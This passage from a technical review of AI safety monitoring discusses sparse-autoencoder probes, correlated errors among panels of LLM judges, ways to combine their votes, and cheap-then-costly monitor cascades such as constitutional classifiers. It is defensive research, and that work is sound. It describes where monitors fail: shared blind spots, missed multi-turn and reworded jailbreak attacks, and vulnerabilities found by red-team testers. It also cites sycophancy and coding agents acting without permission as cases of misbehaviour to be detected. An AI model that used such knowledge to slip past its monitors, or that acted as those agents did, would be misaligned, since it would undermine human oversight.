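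The measured advantage of sparse probes depends on which methods they are compared with. Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a small advantage for sparse probes that used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave their sparse probes this information, the share of datasets on which these probes beat the ordinary methods rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% once the ordinary methods included a probe that could also use the whole text.

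A very small k did help in one case. In a well-known dataset of grammar judgements, about a quarter of the labels differed from the majority vote of three large language models. On those examples, a probe using a single autoencoder feature matched the majority vote more often than a 128-feature probe, which in turn matched it more often than logistic regression. A one-feature probe has little capacity to learn labelling mistakes. But across the whole dataset, the three methods were about equally accurate.

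How much accuracy a probe loses by using only a few neurons depends partly on the property it detects. Gurnee and colleagues looked for a neuron that responds to false statements and didn't find one. Their probes kept improving as they used more neurons, up to about 1,024, where accuracy reached 90%.

Newer autoencoders may narrow the gap. *Shaped SAEs* (Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) reports that its autoencoders beat both earlier ones and the original activations on SAEBench, a standard set of tests, when the number of features is limited. But this limit puts the original activations at a disadvantage, because individual numbers in the residual stream mean little on their own. The gains were marginal on the 113-dataset benchmark, so the case against sparse probes on those tasks still largely holds.

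### Random features and very few positive examples

A good sparse probe may be only weak evidence that the autoencoder has found the model's real concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) fixed autoencoders' feature directions or activation patterns at random values. These autoencoders scored 0.69 on sparse probing, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones.

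Among thousands of random features, a few will line up with almost any property by chance, and ranking can pick those out. Much of a sparse probe's accuracy may therefore come from the selection step. In artificial data where the researchers knew the true features, three of four leading autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of them, although they explained about 71% of the variance in the activations.

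Safety teams may have only a few positive examples, because a model rarely misbehaves or is rarely caught. This makes features hard to rank. With one positive example, the "average over positives" is just that text's values, and the top features may reflect its topic or length. Tyagi and Heimersheim compared 13 probes trained with few positive examples on detecting spam emails with Gemma-2-9B and dishonest answers with Llama-3.3-70B. The probes included linear probes, attention probes (which learn which tokens to weight most) and sparse probes with k = 1,024.

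Using all the available negative examples gave better results than cutting them down to match the number of positives. The table shows the average gain in AUC over the five best probes.

| Task | Negative examples | Gain with 1–10 positives | Gain with 50–150 positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 1,750 | 0.045 | 0.000 |
| Dishonest answers | 340 | 0.055 | 0.007 |

These averages combine different types of probe, so they show the value of extra negative examples, not of sparse features. The gain on spam also shrank to 0.012 when the researchers tested the probes on text messages instead of emails.

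### Choosing the layer

How easily a probe can read a property may depend on the layer. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for two-word phrases mostly in early layers, and neurons for broad context, such as the language of a passage, mostly in middle layers. Researchers usually train the same kind of probe at several layers and keep the best one, although with few examples a layer may score best by chance.

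Kantamneni and colleagues chose layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, both near the middle, because ordinary probes did best there on average, though the margin in Llama was slim. This procedure may slightly favour ordinary probes, since sparse ones might have done best at other layers. Using one layer for all 113 tasks is also a compromise. Tyagi and Heimersheim reused layer 20 for their spam task and plan to test other layers, because nobody can know in advance which layer suits a new concept.

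A probe can also combine features from several layers. O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Few Bad Neurons* to detect sycophancy, a model's tendency to defer to a user's opinion even when it is wrong. They started with the layers whose features differed most between sycophantic and honest answers, and used greedy selection to find the most accurate combination. They then trained one probe on the features from all the chosen layers and selected features from this pool by probe weight, so layers that predict sycophancy better can contribute more features.

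In principle, combining layers helps when they hold different pieces of the evidence. But the residual stream carries most of its contents from one layer to the next, so many of the added features will be near duplicates. It is unclear how much O'Brien and colleagues gained. In one passage they report 93–100% accuracy for the autoencoder probe and 100% for a probe on ordinary activations, but in another they report 80% and about 60%. The two pairs of figures conflict on which probe is better, and neither pair compares a combination of layers with its best single layer.

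### Predicting a property without using it

A feature can predict a property because of an accident in the dataset. In a collection of human and AI-written texts, Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that separated the two with an AUC of 0.82. It responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts more often ended with a full stop, and the human ones with a space. Another feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 on French translations of the texts.

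A feature used in a monitor only needs to predict the property of interest on the inputs the monitor will receive. Explaining or changing the model's behaviour requires a feature that the model uses, because the model may represent a property without using that representation to produce its answer. Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons that predict whether a named person is alive, or what their occupation is. Ablating these neurons one at a time barely affected the model's answers to the same questions. Either the neurons only responded to a fact the model had already computed, or other neurons carried the same information.

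Some predictive neurons also affect the model's loss. Setting one French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest Pythia model. In the largest, which has about 40 times as many neurons, ablating one such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%.

O'Brien and colleagues used their probe to choose about 3% of the neurons in Gemma-2-2B and retrained only those. The model's preference for sycophantic answers fell from 91% to 50% on questions about language research and from 90% to 50% on philosophy, but rose from 50% to 80% on politics. Retraining the chosen neurons can therefore change the behaviour, but the results don't show that those neurons had caused it. None of the baselines retrained a random 3% of neurons, which might also have changed the behaviour.

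Ranking features by ablation effect instead of prediction can select features that don't reappear when the autoencoder is retrained, as Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained autoencoders on GPT-2 several times from different random starting points. On average, 47 of the 50 features with the largest ablation effects had no close match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random.

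This happens because, in the middle layers of many models, one direction accounts for most of the variation in the activations. Each autoencoder rebuilds that direction from a different group of features, whose other components cancel out. Ablating one feature breaks the cancellation and damages the output, even if the feature represents nothing that the model uses. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, 73–99.5% of the top 50 features in the affected models had a match in another run.

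## Choosing a panel of monitors whose errors overlap

Monitors can duplicate one another, just as a probe's features can. An operator adds a second monitor to detect problems that the first one misses, but two language models trained on similar text may miss the same problems. To choose a good panel, the operator needs to know how often the monitors' errors coincide as well as how accurate each monitor is. Most measurements of this overlap come from language models acting as judges, often on tasks other than detecting misbehaviour, so the amount of overlap may differ for safety monitors.

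### From independent to correlated errors

The case for panels dates to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided that each voter is right more than half the time and the voters err independently. If independent voters are each right 80% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 89.6% of the time, and a majority vote of nine is right 98.0% of the time. But if all nine make their errors on the same items, the majority is still right only 80% of the time.

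Real panels fall between these extremes. To find out where, researchers record a 1 for each item a judge gets wrong and a 0 for each it gets right, then calculate the correlation between every pair of judges' records. A correlation of 0 means one judge's errors give no information about the other's, and a correlation of 1 means the two err on exactly the same items.

Let v be the variance of one judge's record. The average of k independent records has a variance of v/k. If the mean correlation between pairs is r, the variance is larger, at (v/k) × (1 + (k − 1) × r). The effective number of votes is the number of independent judges whose average would have that same variance:

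n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

For nine judges with a mean correlation of 0.391, n_eff is 9 / 4.128, or 2.18. As k grows, n_eff approaches 1/r, which is 2.56 here, so no number of judges with this mean correlation would carry as much information as three independent ones.

The formula doesn't account for accuracy. Nine coin tosses would count as nine effective votes, so a panel with more effective votes isn't necessarily better.

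### Nine judges and the best one among them

The correlation of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, in which Guneet Kohli of Apple tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from seven families. In the main test, each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences from the MNLI dataset and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct. SNLI, another dataset, has the same task with different sentences. In AlphaNLI, the task is to choose which of two hypotheses better explains a situation, and in RewardBench it is to choose the better of two answers to a prompt.

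Kohli also simulated a panel of judges that erred independently of one another. Each simulated judge had the same pattern of errors as a real one, including its higher error rate on items people disagreed on.

| Test | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Independent judges (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
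| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel never clearly beat its best member, and on SNLI it did much worse. An operator would need labelled data to know which judge is best. Choosing that judge on the same items used for the comparison slightly inflates its score, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of 6.5 points.

Agreement among the judges was also weaker evidence than it looked. All nine gave the same label on 319 of the MNLI pairs, and that label was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if the judges had been independent. An operator who treats a unanimous "no problem" as near-proof of safety would similarly overestimate what agreement shows.

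Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or adding randomness to the judges' answers left the effective number of votes between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

Using models from different companies didn't help much either. Pairs from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different families. The three most correlated pairs were all from different families, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each family, the remaining seven had 1.93 effective votes, fewer than an average panel of seven. Kohli's explanation is that the best judges tend to fail on the same hard items.

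Measured correlations are a better guide than brand names, as the results for every possible panel on MNLI show.

| Judges on the panel | Effective votes, average panel | Effective votes, best panel |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 3 | 1.69 | 1.95 |
| 5 | 1.96 | 2.17 |
| 7 | 2.09 | 2.22 |
| 9 | 2.18 | 2.18 |

The best five judges provide almost as many effective votes as all nine. Dropping a judge can also raise accuracy. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro made the majority vote 1.3 percentage points more accurate (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 2.6). Six of the nine possible removals improved accuracy, but most of those gains were under one point, so some may be noise.

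### How far the result reaches

Many of the sentence pairs have no clear answer. At least 80% of people agreed on the label for only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI pairs. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, but on average 35% of people chose the same answer as the panel on those pairs. Some of the shared "errors" are therefore answers that many people consider correct.

But ambiguity is only part of the explanation. The panel still had just 2.67 effective votes on the 179 clear pairs. It had fewer effective votes on RewardBench than on any of the sentence tests, even though RewardBench has fixed correct answers instead of a human majority.

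A panel can have a low effective number of votes because some items are harder for everyone, even if the judges share no flaw. Kohli drew ten human labels at random for each item, so the labels were independent given the item, but they still amounted to only 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. Differences in difficulty explained at most about a third of the gap between the real panel and the simulated independent one. But this analysis measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and an item that people find easy can still be hard for language models.

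The ceiling of 2.56 votes holds only if any added judges are as correlated with the panel as its current members are with each other. Suppose an operator adds a tenth judge whose errors are unrelated to those of the other nine. The mean correlation over all 45 pairs falls to 0.313, and the panel has 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.313) = 2.62 effective votes, which is above the ceiling. If all ten judges are equally accurate, giving the new judge more weight can raise the total to 2.18 + 1 = 3.18. The operator therefore has reason to look for a different kind of monitor, such as a probe or a human reviewer, although Kohli did not test whether either would err independently of the models.

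### The error that more judges can't remove

Turkmen and colleagues give a simple proof of the earlier result that the k most accurate models are the best choice if errors are independent. If a judge is wrong 20% of the time and you flip its answers at random one time in three, the altered answers are wrong 0.8 × ⅓ + 0.2 × ⅔ = 40% of the time. You can therefore use the better judge to simulate an independent judge with a 40% error rate, so replacing the better judge with the worse one can't help.

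The argument fails when the judges' errors are correlated, because random flipping can't reproduce a weaker judge that is right on the items where the rest of the panel is wrong.

To see what correlation does to a large panel, Turkmen and colleagues model each judge's performance on a question as a hidden score:

score = √ρ × U + √(1 − ρ) × (the judge's own noise).

U is the same for every judge and can represent how easy the question is. Both U and the noise follow a standard normal distribution, and ρ is the correlation between two judges' scores. A judge errs when its score falls below a threshold chosen to match that judge's accuracy.

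If U is low enough, every judge is more likely to be wrong than right on that question, and a very large panel will almost certainly get it wrong. The panel's error rate therefore can't fall below the share of questions on which this happens:

floor = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − accuracy) / √ρ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. For judges with 80% accuracy, Φ⁻¹(0.2) is −0.84. With ρ at 0.25, dividing by 0.5 gives −1.68, and the floor is 4.6%. With ρ at 0.55, dividing by 0.74 gives −1.13, and the floor is 12.8%. A single judge is wrong 20% of the time, so an unlimited number of extra judges would remove barely a third of its errors in the second case.

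The ρ in this formula is the correlation between hidden scores, whereas the formula for effective votes uses the correlation between errors. ρ is usually the larger. For judges with 80% accuracy, a ρ of 0.55 corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.33.

The formula also assumes that all the judges are equally accurate and equally correlated. Turkmen and colleagues tested twelve models on medical exam questions and found an average accuracy of 74.6% and an average ρ of 0.55. An unlimited panel of judges that all matched those averages would have an error rate of 18.6%, but the most accurate of the twelve models alone was wrong only 17.1% of the time. When judges differ this much, choosing the right ones can reduce errors more than adding judges does.

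### Choosing judges by the information they add

When models' errors are correlated, Turkmen and colleagues select the panel greedily, adding at each step the model that contributes the most new information about the correct answer. The 63% guarantee for greedy selection would cover this method only if the shared difficulty of each question were known. Each model answers true or false, so a panel of five can produce 32 patterns of answers. For each pattern, the method finds the questions with known answers that produced it and uses their more common correct answer as the panel's verdict.

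Let Y be the correct answer, Xⱼ the answer of candidate j, and Eⱼ a record of whether j is wrong. X_S and E_S are the same quantities for the models already chosen, and I(A; B) is the mutual information between A and B, the same measure as in the sensor example. If the models' errors don't depend on whether the statement is true or false, the new information from candidate j is

I(Y; Xⱼ) − I(Xⱼ; X_S) + I(Eⱼ; E_S).

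A common way to encourage diversity uses only the first two terms, rewarding accuracy and penalising agreement. But accurate judges agree mainly when they are both right, so penalising agreement partly penalises accuracy. This is why the last term rewards overlapping errors.

Suppose the panel already has one judge with 90% accuracy, and there are two candidates for the next place. The strong candidate is also 90% accurate but repeats half of the present judge's errors. The weak candidate is only 66% accurate but errs independently. The amounts of information, in bits, are:

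| Candidate | Information alone | Overlap in answers | Overlap in errors | Accuracy minus agreement | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Weak | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

A rule that penalises agreement treats the strong candidate as worthless and selects the weak one, although the strong one adds about three times as much information.

The same thing happened with the medical questions. Both methods started with GPT-5-chat, which was right 83.1% of the time. In one representative run, the diversity method then added Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4.1-nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which were 66% to 71% accurate. Greedy selection with all three terms added GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2, which were 76% to 82% accurate and came from three developers.

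The table shows average error rates on the medical questions and on MMLU, the general-knowledge test. The researchers first turned both into true-or-false statements. They then estimated the information from 80% of the statements and tested the panels on the rest, repeating this 30 times with different splits and model settings.

| Panel | Medical questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 17.1% | 15.1% |
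| Five most accurate models | 17.0% | 14.9% |
| Five chosen by accuracy minus agreement | 17.3% | 14.9% |
| Five chosen by greedy information | 16.3% | 14.2% |
| All models (12 medical, 13 MMLU) | 18.8% | 17.1% |

Greedy selection does best, but the gain is small. On the medical questions, it removes about one in twenty of the best single model's errors and requires five model calls instead of one. The results also varied by about 0.8 points between repetitions, which is as large as the gain. But greedy selection beat the most accurate models at every panel size from three to eight on both tests, so the advantage is probably real.

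On film reviews, a panel could do barely better than a single judge. The models were 91% to 96% accurate at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and their average ρ was 0.90. Under the error-floor formula, a panel of judges with that correlation, each 94% accurate, could never get below an error rate of 5.1%, compared with 6% for one judge.

Using every model gave the worst results in the table, partly because of the lookup method. Twelve models can produce 4,096 patterns of answers, and the method had only about 6,700 medical statements to learn from, so many patterns were rare or missing. A vote weighted by each model's accuracy avoids this problem, but its error rate with all twelve models was still 18.2%.

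### When one monitor can raise the alarm alone

An operator can combine safety monitors' outputs by rules other than majority vote. With two monitors, the operator can act if either raises an alarm, or only if both do. Correlation between the monitors' errors has opposite effects under these two rules.

Suppose each of two monitors misses 10% of problems. If one alarm is enough to flag a problem, the pair misses only the problems that both monitors miss. That is 1% of problems if their misses are independent and 10% if they miss exactly the same ones. If both monitors must raise the alarm, the pair misses every problem that either monitor misses. That is 19% if their misses are independent (1 − 0.9² = 0.19) and 10% if they are identical.

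False alarms follow the reverse pattern. The table assumes that each monitor also flags 2% of harmless items. Its middle column uses a correlation of 0.39, close to the average for the nine judges.

| | Independent | Correlation of 0.39 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems missed, either may raise the alarm | 1% | 4.5% | 10% |
| Problems missed, both must agree | 19% | 15.5% | 10% |
| False alarms, either may raise the alarm | 4.0% | 3.2% | 2% |
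| False alarms, both must agree | 0.04% | 0.8% | 2% |

A moderate correlation between two monitors' errors removes much of the benefit of adding the second monitor. Under the either-monitor rule, the pair misses more than four times as many problems as two independent monitors would.

The best partners for this rule miss different problems but raise false alarms on the same harmless items. An operator should measure the correlation between monitors' errors separately for problems and for harmless items, because a single average could hide the difference. On MNLI, for example, Kohli's panel had 1.85 effective votes on contradictions but 2.40 on pairs where neither sentence implied or contradicted the other. An operator can also fairly compare the pair with a single monitor set to a lower alarm threshold, which would detect more problems and raise more false alarms without requiring a second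 monitor.

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured how much the rule matters for a larger panel. They asked 14 language models to check feedback that other models had written on students' faulty Python programs. Human experts had labelled about 7.5% of the feedback as invalid. Most of the models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback, so they were far more likely to accept invalid feedback than to reject valid feedback.

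A majority vote can't correct an error that most of the panel makes. Majority voting rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. When votes from any four of the 14 models were enough to reject an item, the panel rejected 30.9% of the invalid feedback and accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. In a batch of 1,000 items, 75 of them invalid, this rule would correctly reject about 23 invalid items and wrongly reject about 42 valid ones.

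The veto is an improvement, but it still misses more than two thirds of the invalid items. One of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rejected 53.5% of them by itself, although it accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. Jain and colleagues also needed human labels to find that four votes was the right threshold, and a panel with a different bias would need a different one.

### Combining rules that allow for dependence

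More elaborate ways of combining the nine judges' votes helped little. Kohli tried weighting each judge by its accuracy and using Dawid–Skene, a 1979 method that estimates each judge's error rates without knowing the correct answers. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the majority vote and the simulated independent panel on any test. Choosing weights based on the correlations between judges closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench, but made the panel less accurate than the majority vote on AlphaNLI. Kohli concludes that the panel is limited by the judges themselves, not by how their votes are combined.

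That conclusion may be too strong. Accuracy weights and Dawid–Skene both treat judges as independent once the correct answer is fixed, so they count redundant agreement as extra evidence. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, drop this assumption. Let Jⱼ be 1 if judge j votes yes and 0 if it votes no. Their panel answers yes when

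b₀ + sum of aⱼJⱼ over judges + sum of bⱼₖJⱼJₖ over pairs of judges

is at least zero. The pair terms can reduce the weight of agreement between two judges that tend to vote yes together even when the answer is no. They can also make agreement informative in itself, as with the judges described earlier who each seem to answer at random but agree exactly when a statement is true.

The method works without correct answers. It assigns each item a probability of being a yes, uses these probabilities to estimate how the judges vote on yes items and on no items, revises the probabilities, and repeats. A simpler version assumes that the judges depend on one another in the same way on yes items and no items. The pair terms then cancel out, leaving a weighted vote whose weights account for the dependence.

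The researchers tested ten judges, including three Claude models and three Llama models. The judges had to decide whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic, and whether a news summary was accurate.

| Task | Simple majority | Weighted vote, assuming independence | Simpler dependence model | Full dependence model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80.4% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
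| Toxicity | 69.5% | 69.4% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Summaries | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% | 80.1% |

Allowing for dependence raises accuracy by 6 to 10 points over the weighted vote, a much larger gain than any in Kohli's experiments. The comparison with a simple majority is less informative because, on summaries, most of the improvement over the majority comes from the ordinary weighted vote, which can correct for judges that lean towards one answer.

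The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other, because they used different tasks, mostly different judges and different combining methods. Balasubramanian and colleagues' main comparison also leaves out the best single judge, so their results are good evidence that an operator who already has a panel can combine its votes better, but not that the panel is better than its best member. The full model also needs plenty of data. With ten judges, it estimates 110 weights (for each of the two answers, ten for single judges and 45 for pairs), and the researchers fitted it to between 1,000 and 3,000 items per task.

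### Averaging graded scores

All these panels vote for one of a few labels. A monitor can instead grade how serious a problem is, and there is some evidence that averaging grades works better than counting votes. Apollo Research, which develops monitors for AI agents, tested this on coding agents, models that write and run software with little supervision. Its *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) compares 16 judges on 2,904 trajectories, or records of an agent's work. Each judge read a whole trajectory and graded it from 1 to 10 for one type of failure, such as exposed passwords, unwanted deletions or ignored instructions.

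The researchers had a language model insert the failures into real coding sessions. To produce a reference grade for each trajectory, they told several models which failure had been inserted and had them score the trajectory, then review and correct the grade. The researchers checked 100 of these grades by hand and agreed with 99.

To measure shared errors, they subtracted each judge's grade from the reference and correlated these differences between judges. The correlation reached 0.78 between Claude models and 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. At 0.78, two judges provide only 2 / 1.78 = 1.12 effective votes. The Gemini models showed no comparable pattern. Family still mattered more here than for Kohli's panel. This is another reason to measure overlap on one's own task instead of inferring it from developers' names.

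Apollo Research measured how closely each judge's ranking of the trajectories matched the reference ranking, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Best panel of each size | Rank correlation with the reference |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.92 |

These panels beat their best member, unlike the nine-judge majority. One possible reason is that averaging the grades uses information that a majority vote loses. If three judges give grades of 10, 6 and 6 and the alarm threshold is 7, a majority vote doesn't raise the alarm, because only one grade reaches the threshold and the vote doesn't count how far above it that grade is. The average is 7.3, which is enough to raise the alarm.

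The average of the judges' grades is never further from the reference than the individual grades are on average, but a majority vote can be less accurate than the average judge. Suppose all three judges on a panel are right on half of the items, and exactly one is right on each of the others. Their average accuracy is 67%, but the majority is right only 50% of the time.

Averaging judges' grades helps more when their errors point in opposite directions, as two of Apollo Research's examples illustrate. In one, an agent that was supposed to fix a bug also ran a full production process without permission. The reference grade was 8. Opus 4.8 gave it 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro 6 and GPT-5.5 7, for an average of 6. All three grades were too low, so their errors did not cancel. In the other example, an agent saved a website token that was public by design, and the reference grade was 2. The same three judges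 gave 3, 1 and 7, for an average of 3.7. That average was off by 1.7 points, compared with a mean error of 2.3 for the individual judges, because Gemini's low grade offset part of the other two errors.

Running one model several times and averaging its grades helped less. Averaging reduces random variation between runs, but it doesn't correct a model that consistently grades too leniently. Even for small models, calling a different model was almost always a better use of money than calling the same one again.

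Some of the difference between these results and those for majority votes may come from choosing the panel rather than from averaging grades. Apollo Research reports the best pair and the best trio from 16 judges, which can form 560 different trios. It selected and tested them on the same trajectories, so it describes the gains as an upper limit (see the section on selection errors). Kohli used all nine judges regardless of quality.

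Language models produced the reference grades, so a judge scores well by agreeing with other language models, whether or not they are right. The grading process also combined several models, which might favour panels that do the same. If a reference grade is wrong, all the judges will appear to share an error, which inflates the correlations between their errors. The failures were artificial, and only 45 trajectories had the highest grade of 10, so the results are little evidence of how the judges would handle the most serious incidents.

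Improving from 0.90 to 0.92 roughly doubles the price, from $0.42 to $0.89 per trajectory. Panels may be more useful for operators with small budgets, since Apollo Research found that the average of two inexpensive models often beat a single expensive one. For a cheap pair, it recommends Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Nano, at about $0.044 per trajectory. It also lists GPT-5.4 Nano among the models that are rarely worth using alone, so an operator who ranked the 16 judges individually would probably have overlooked it.

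## Using a cheap monitor to decide when a costly one runs

The operator of a panel pays for every judge on every item. A cascade avoids most of that expense by running the costly monitor only on items that a cheap one selects.

### What a cascade costs and what it can detect

The simplest cascade has three steps:

1. The cheap monitor scores every item.
2. If the score is below a threshold, the operator treats the item as harmless and doesn't check it further.
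3. Otherwise, the costly monitor examines the item and decides whether to raise the alarm.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, give the average cost per item as

cost = cheap cost + share passed on × costly cost.

They calculate the share from harmless items alone, because they assume that harmful ones are a negligible part of real traffic.

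Suppose an operator handles 100,000 items a day and pays $0.04 per item to run the costly monitor. Checking everything costs $4,000 a day. If a cheap monitor passes on only 5% of items, the costly one costs $200 a day, plus whatever the cheap one costs. A probe would add almost nothing, but a small language model at $0.002 per item would add another $200, half of the total.

Now suppose that 100 of the items are real problems. The cheap monitor passes on 90 of them, and the costly one detects 95% of those, so the cascade detects 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of all problems. Even a perfect costly monitor would raise the total only to 90%, because it never sees the other ten. Lowering the cheap monitor's threshold may achieve more. If it passes on 10% of items, including 96 of the problems, the cascade detects 91.2%. The extra $200 a day then comes to about $35 per additional problem detected.

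This cascade raises an alarm only when both monitors flag an input, which adds misses but removes false alarms. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a cascade sometimes did slightly better than its second monitor alone. They think this is because the two monitors make different errors, so a low first threshold screens out many of the second monitor's false alarms and few of its correct ones. Their best first monitors cut computation more than tenfold with little loss of performance. However, nobody had attacked these cascades directly, and the researchers warn that the results may not hold against people who do.

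### Three rules for what to pass on

| Rule | Items the costly monitor examines | What happens to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | Everything above one threshold | The operator treats them as harmless |
| Most uncertain scores | Everything between two thresholds | Low scores count as harmless, and high scores raise the alarm at once |
| Scores near the median | A fixed share from the middle of the ranking | They keep the cheap monitor's score |

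McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, used the median rule. Their probe uses the activations of Llama-3.3-70B to flag conversations where a mistake could cause significant harm, such as requests for medical advice. They ranked items by probe score, sent those nearest the median to a second model, and averaged the two scores. They also tried sending the highest- or lowest-ranked items, and replacing the probe's score with the second model's instead of averaging them, but the median rule with averaging gave the most consistent results.

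The cascade performed as well when it sent 40% of the items to its second model, a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, as that model did alone on all of them. Adding a one-billion-parameter model to the probe also improved the results, even though that model was worse than the probe on its own. The cascade came close to the performance of the strongest monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, with a fraction of the compute.

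However, McKenzie and colleagues balanced their test sets so that half the items were high-stakes. The median item then falls roughly where the two groups meet, where the costly monitor helps most. When real problems are rare, the median item is an ordinary, harmless one.

For example, suppose again that 100 of 100,000 items are real problems. Suppose also that the scores of problems and harmless items follow normal distributions of equal width, and that the probe ranks a random problem above a random harmless item 91% of the time, close to the average in the study. The operator can send 5,000 items to the second monitor.

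| Items passed on | Real problems among them, if 100 exist | Real problems among them, if half of all items are problems |
|---|---|---|
| The 5,000 nearest the median | About 1 | About 2,500 |
| The 5,000 with the highest scores | About 60 | Nearly 5,000 |

Under the median rule, the other 99 problems keep their probe scores, so they can still trigger an alarm. But the second model runs almost entirely on harmless items, so the cascade would do little better than the probe alone. At a threshold that flags 1% of harmless items, the study's best probe detected 43% of high-stakes conversations, and the best language model detected 55%. In the example, the probe would detect 43 problems and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

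McKenzie and colleagues chose the median because their probe's scores were poorly calibrated, so a score of 0.5 didn't mean that an item had an even chance of being high-stakes. For rare problems, an operator could instead centre the band on the score at which the probe would raise the alarm. That score is near the top of the ranking, so the rule would select many of the same items as the highest-scores rule. The main difference is that items with the very highest scores would raise the alarm without a second check. Skipping that check saves little, since few items score so high, and it is safe only if the probe is nearly always right about them.

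Kramár and colleagues set the two thresholds separately in their work on Gemini. Their procedure starts by sending every item to the language model, then moves items back to the probe from either end of the ranking, starting with those that add the least error per call saved. Moving items back sometimes lowers the error, because the probe is right on some items that the language model gets wrong. Past a certain point, sending more items to the language model therefore makes the cascade less accurate as well as more expensive.

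### Probe-first monitoring of Gemini and Claude

The probe and the language model in Kramár and colleagues' cascade have different weaknesses. Both look for requests for help with cyberattacks.

| | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% |
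| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks using known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Missed attacks reworded by another model | 42.5% | 20.7% |

When the probe passed 8% of items to Flash, the cascade had a lower weighted error than either monitor alone. By the cost formula, this should cost about one-twelfth as much as running Flash on everything if the items are equally long. The reduction to one-fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on everything must therefore come from a setting that passes on fewer or shorter items.

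The evidence on missed attacks is weaker. Kramár and colleagues say that their cascade misses fewer attacks than the language model alone, but the chart they cite shows only the weighted error, which counts false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as much as misses. This error could fall even if the cascade missed more attacks.

Anthropic's classifiers screen for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations, which is 19 extra refusals.

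In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compare four designs. They paid testers to attack each one and counted a serious vulnerability when a single attack method drew detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| Design | Relative computing cost | Refusals on real traffic | Serious vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
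| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The formula explains most of the last drop in compute. In the first cascade, the small classifier used a third as much compute as the larger one and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit per item, the cascade uses 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, 77% of it in the first stage. The probe uses almost no compute and passed on 5.5% of traffic, for a total of about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth as much. The cascade contributed less to the earlier drop from 150 to 27.8, because a more efficient second-stage classifier alone cut compute threefold.

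Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* puts the new system's additional compute at about 1%. This is consistent with the table, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% is 0.8%.

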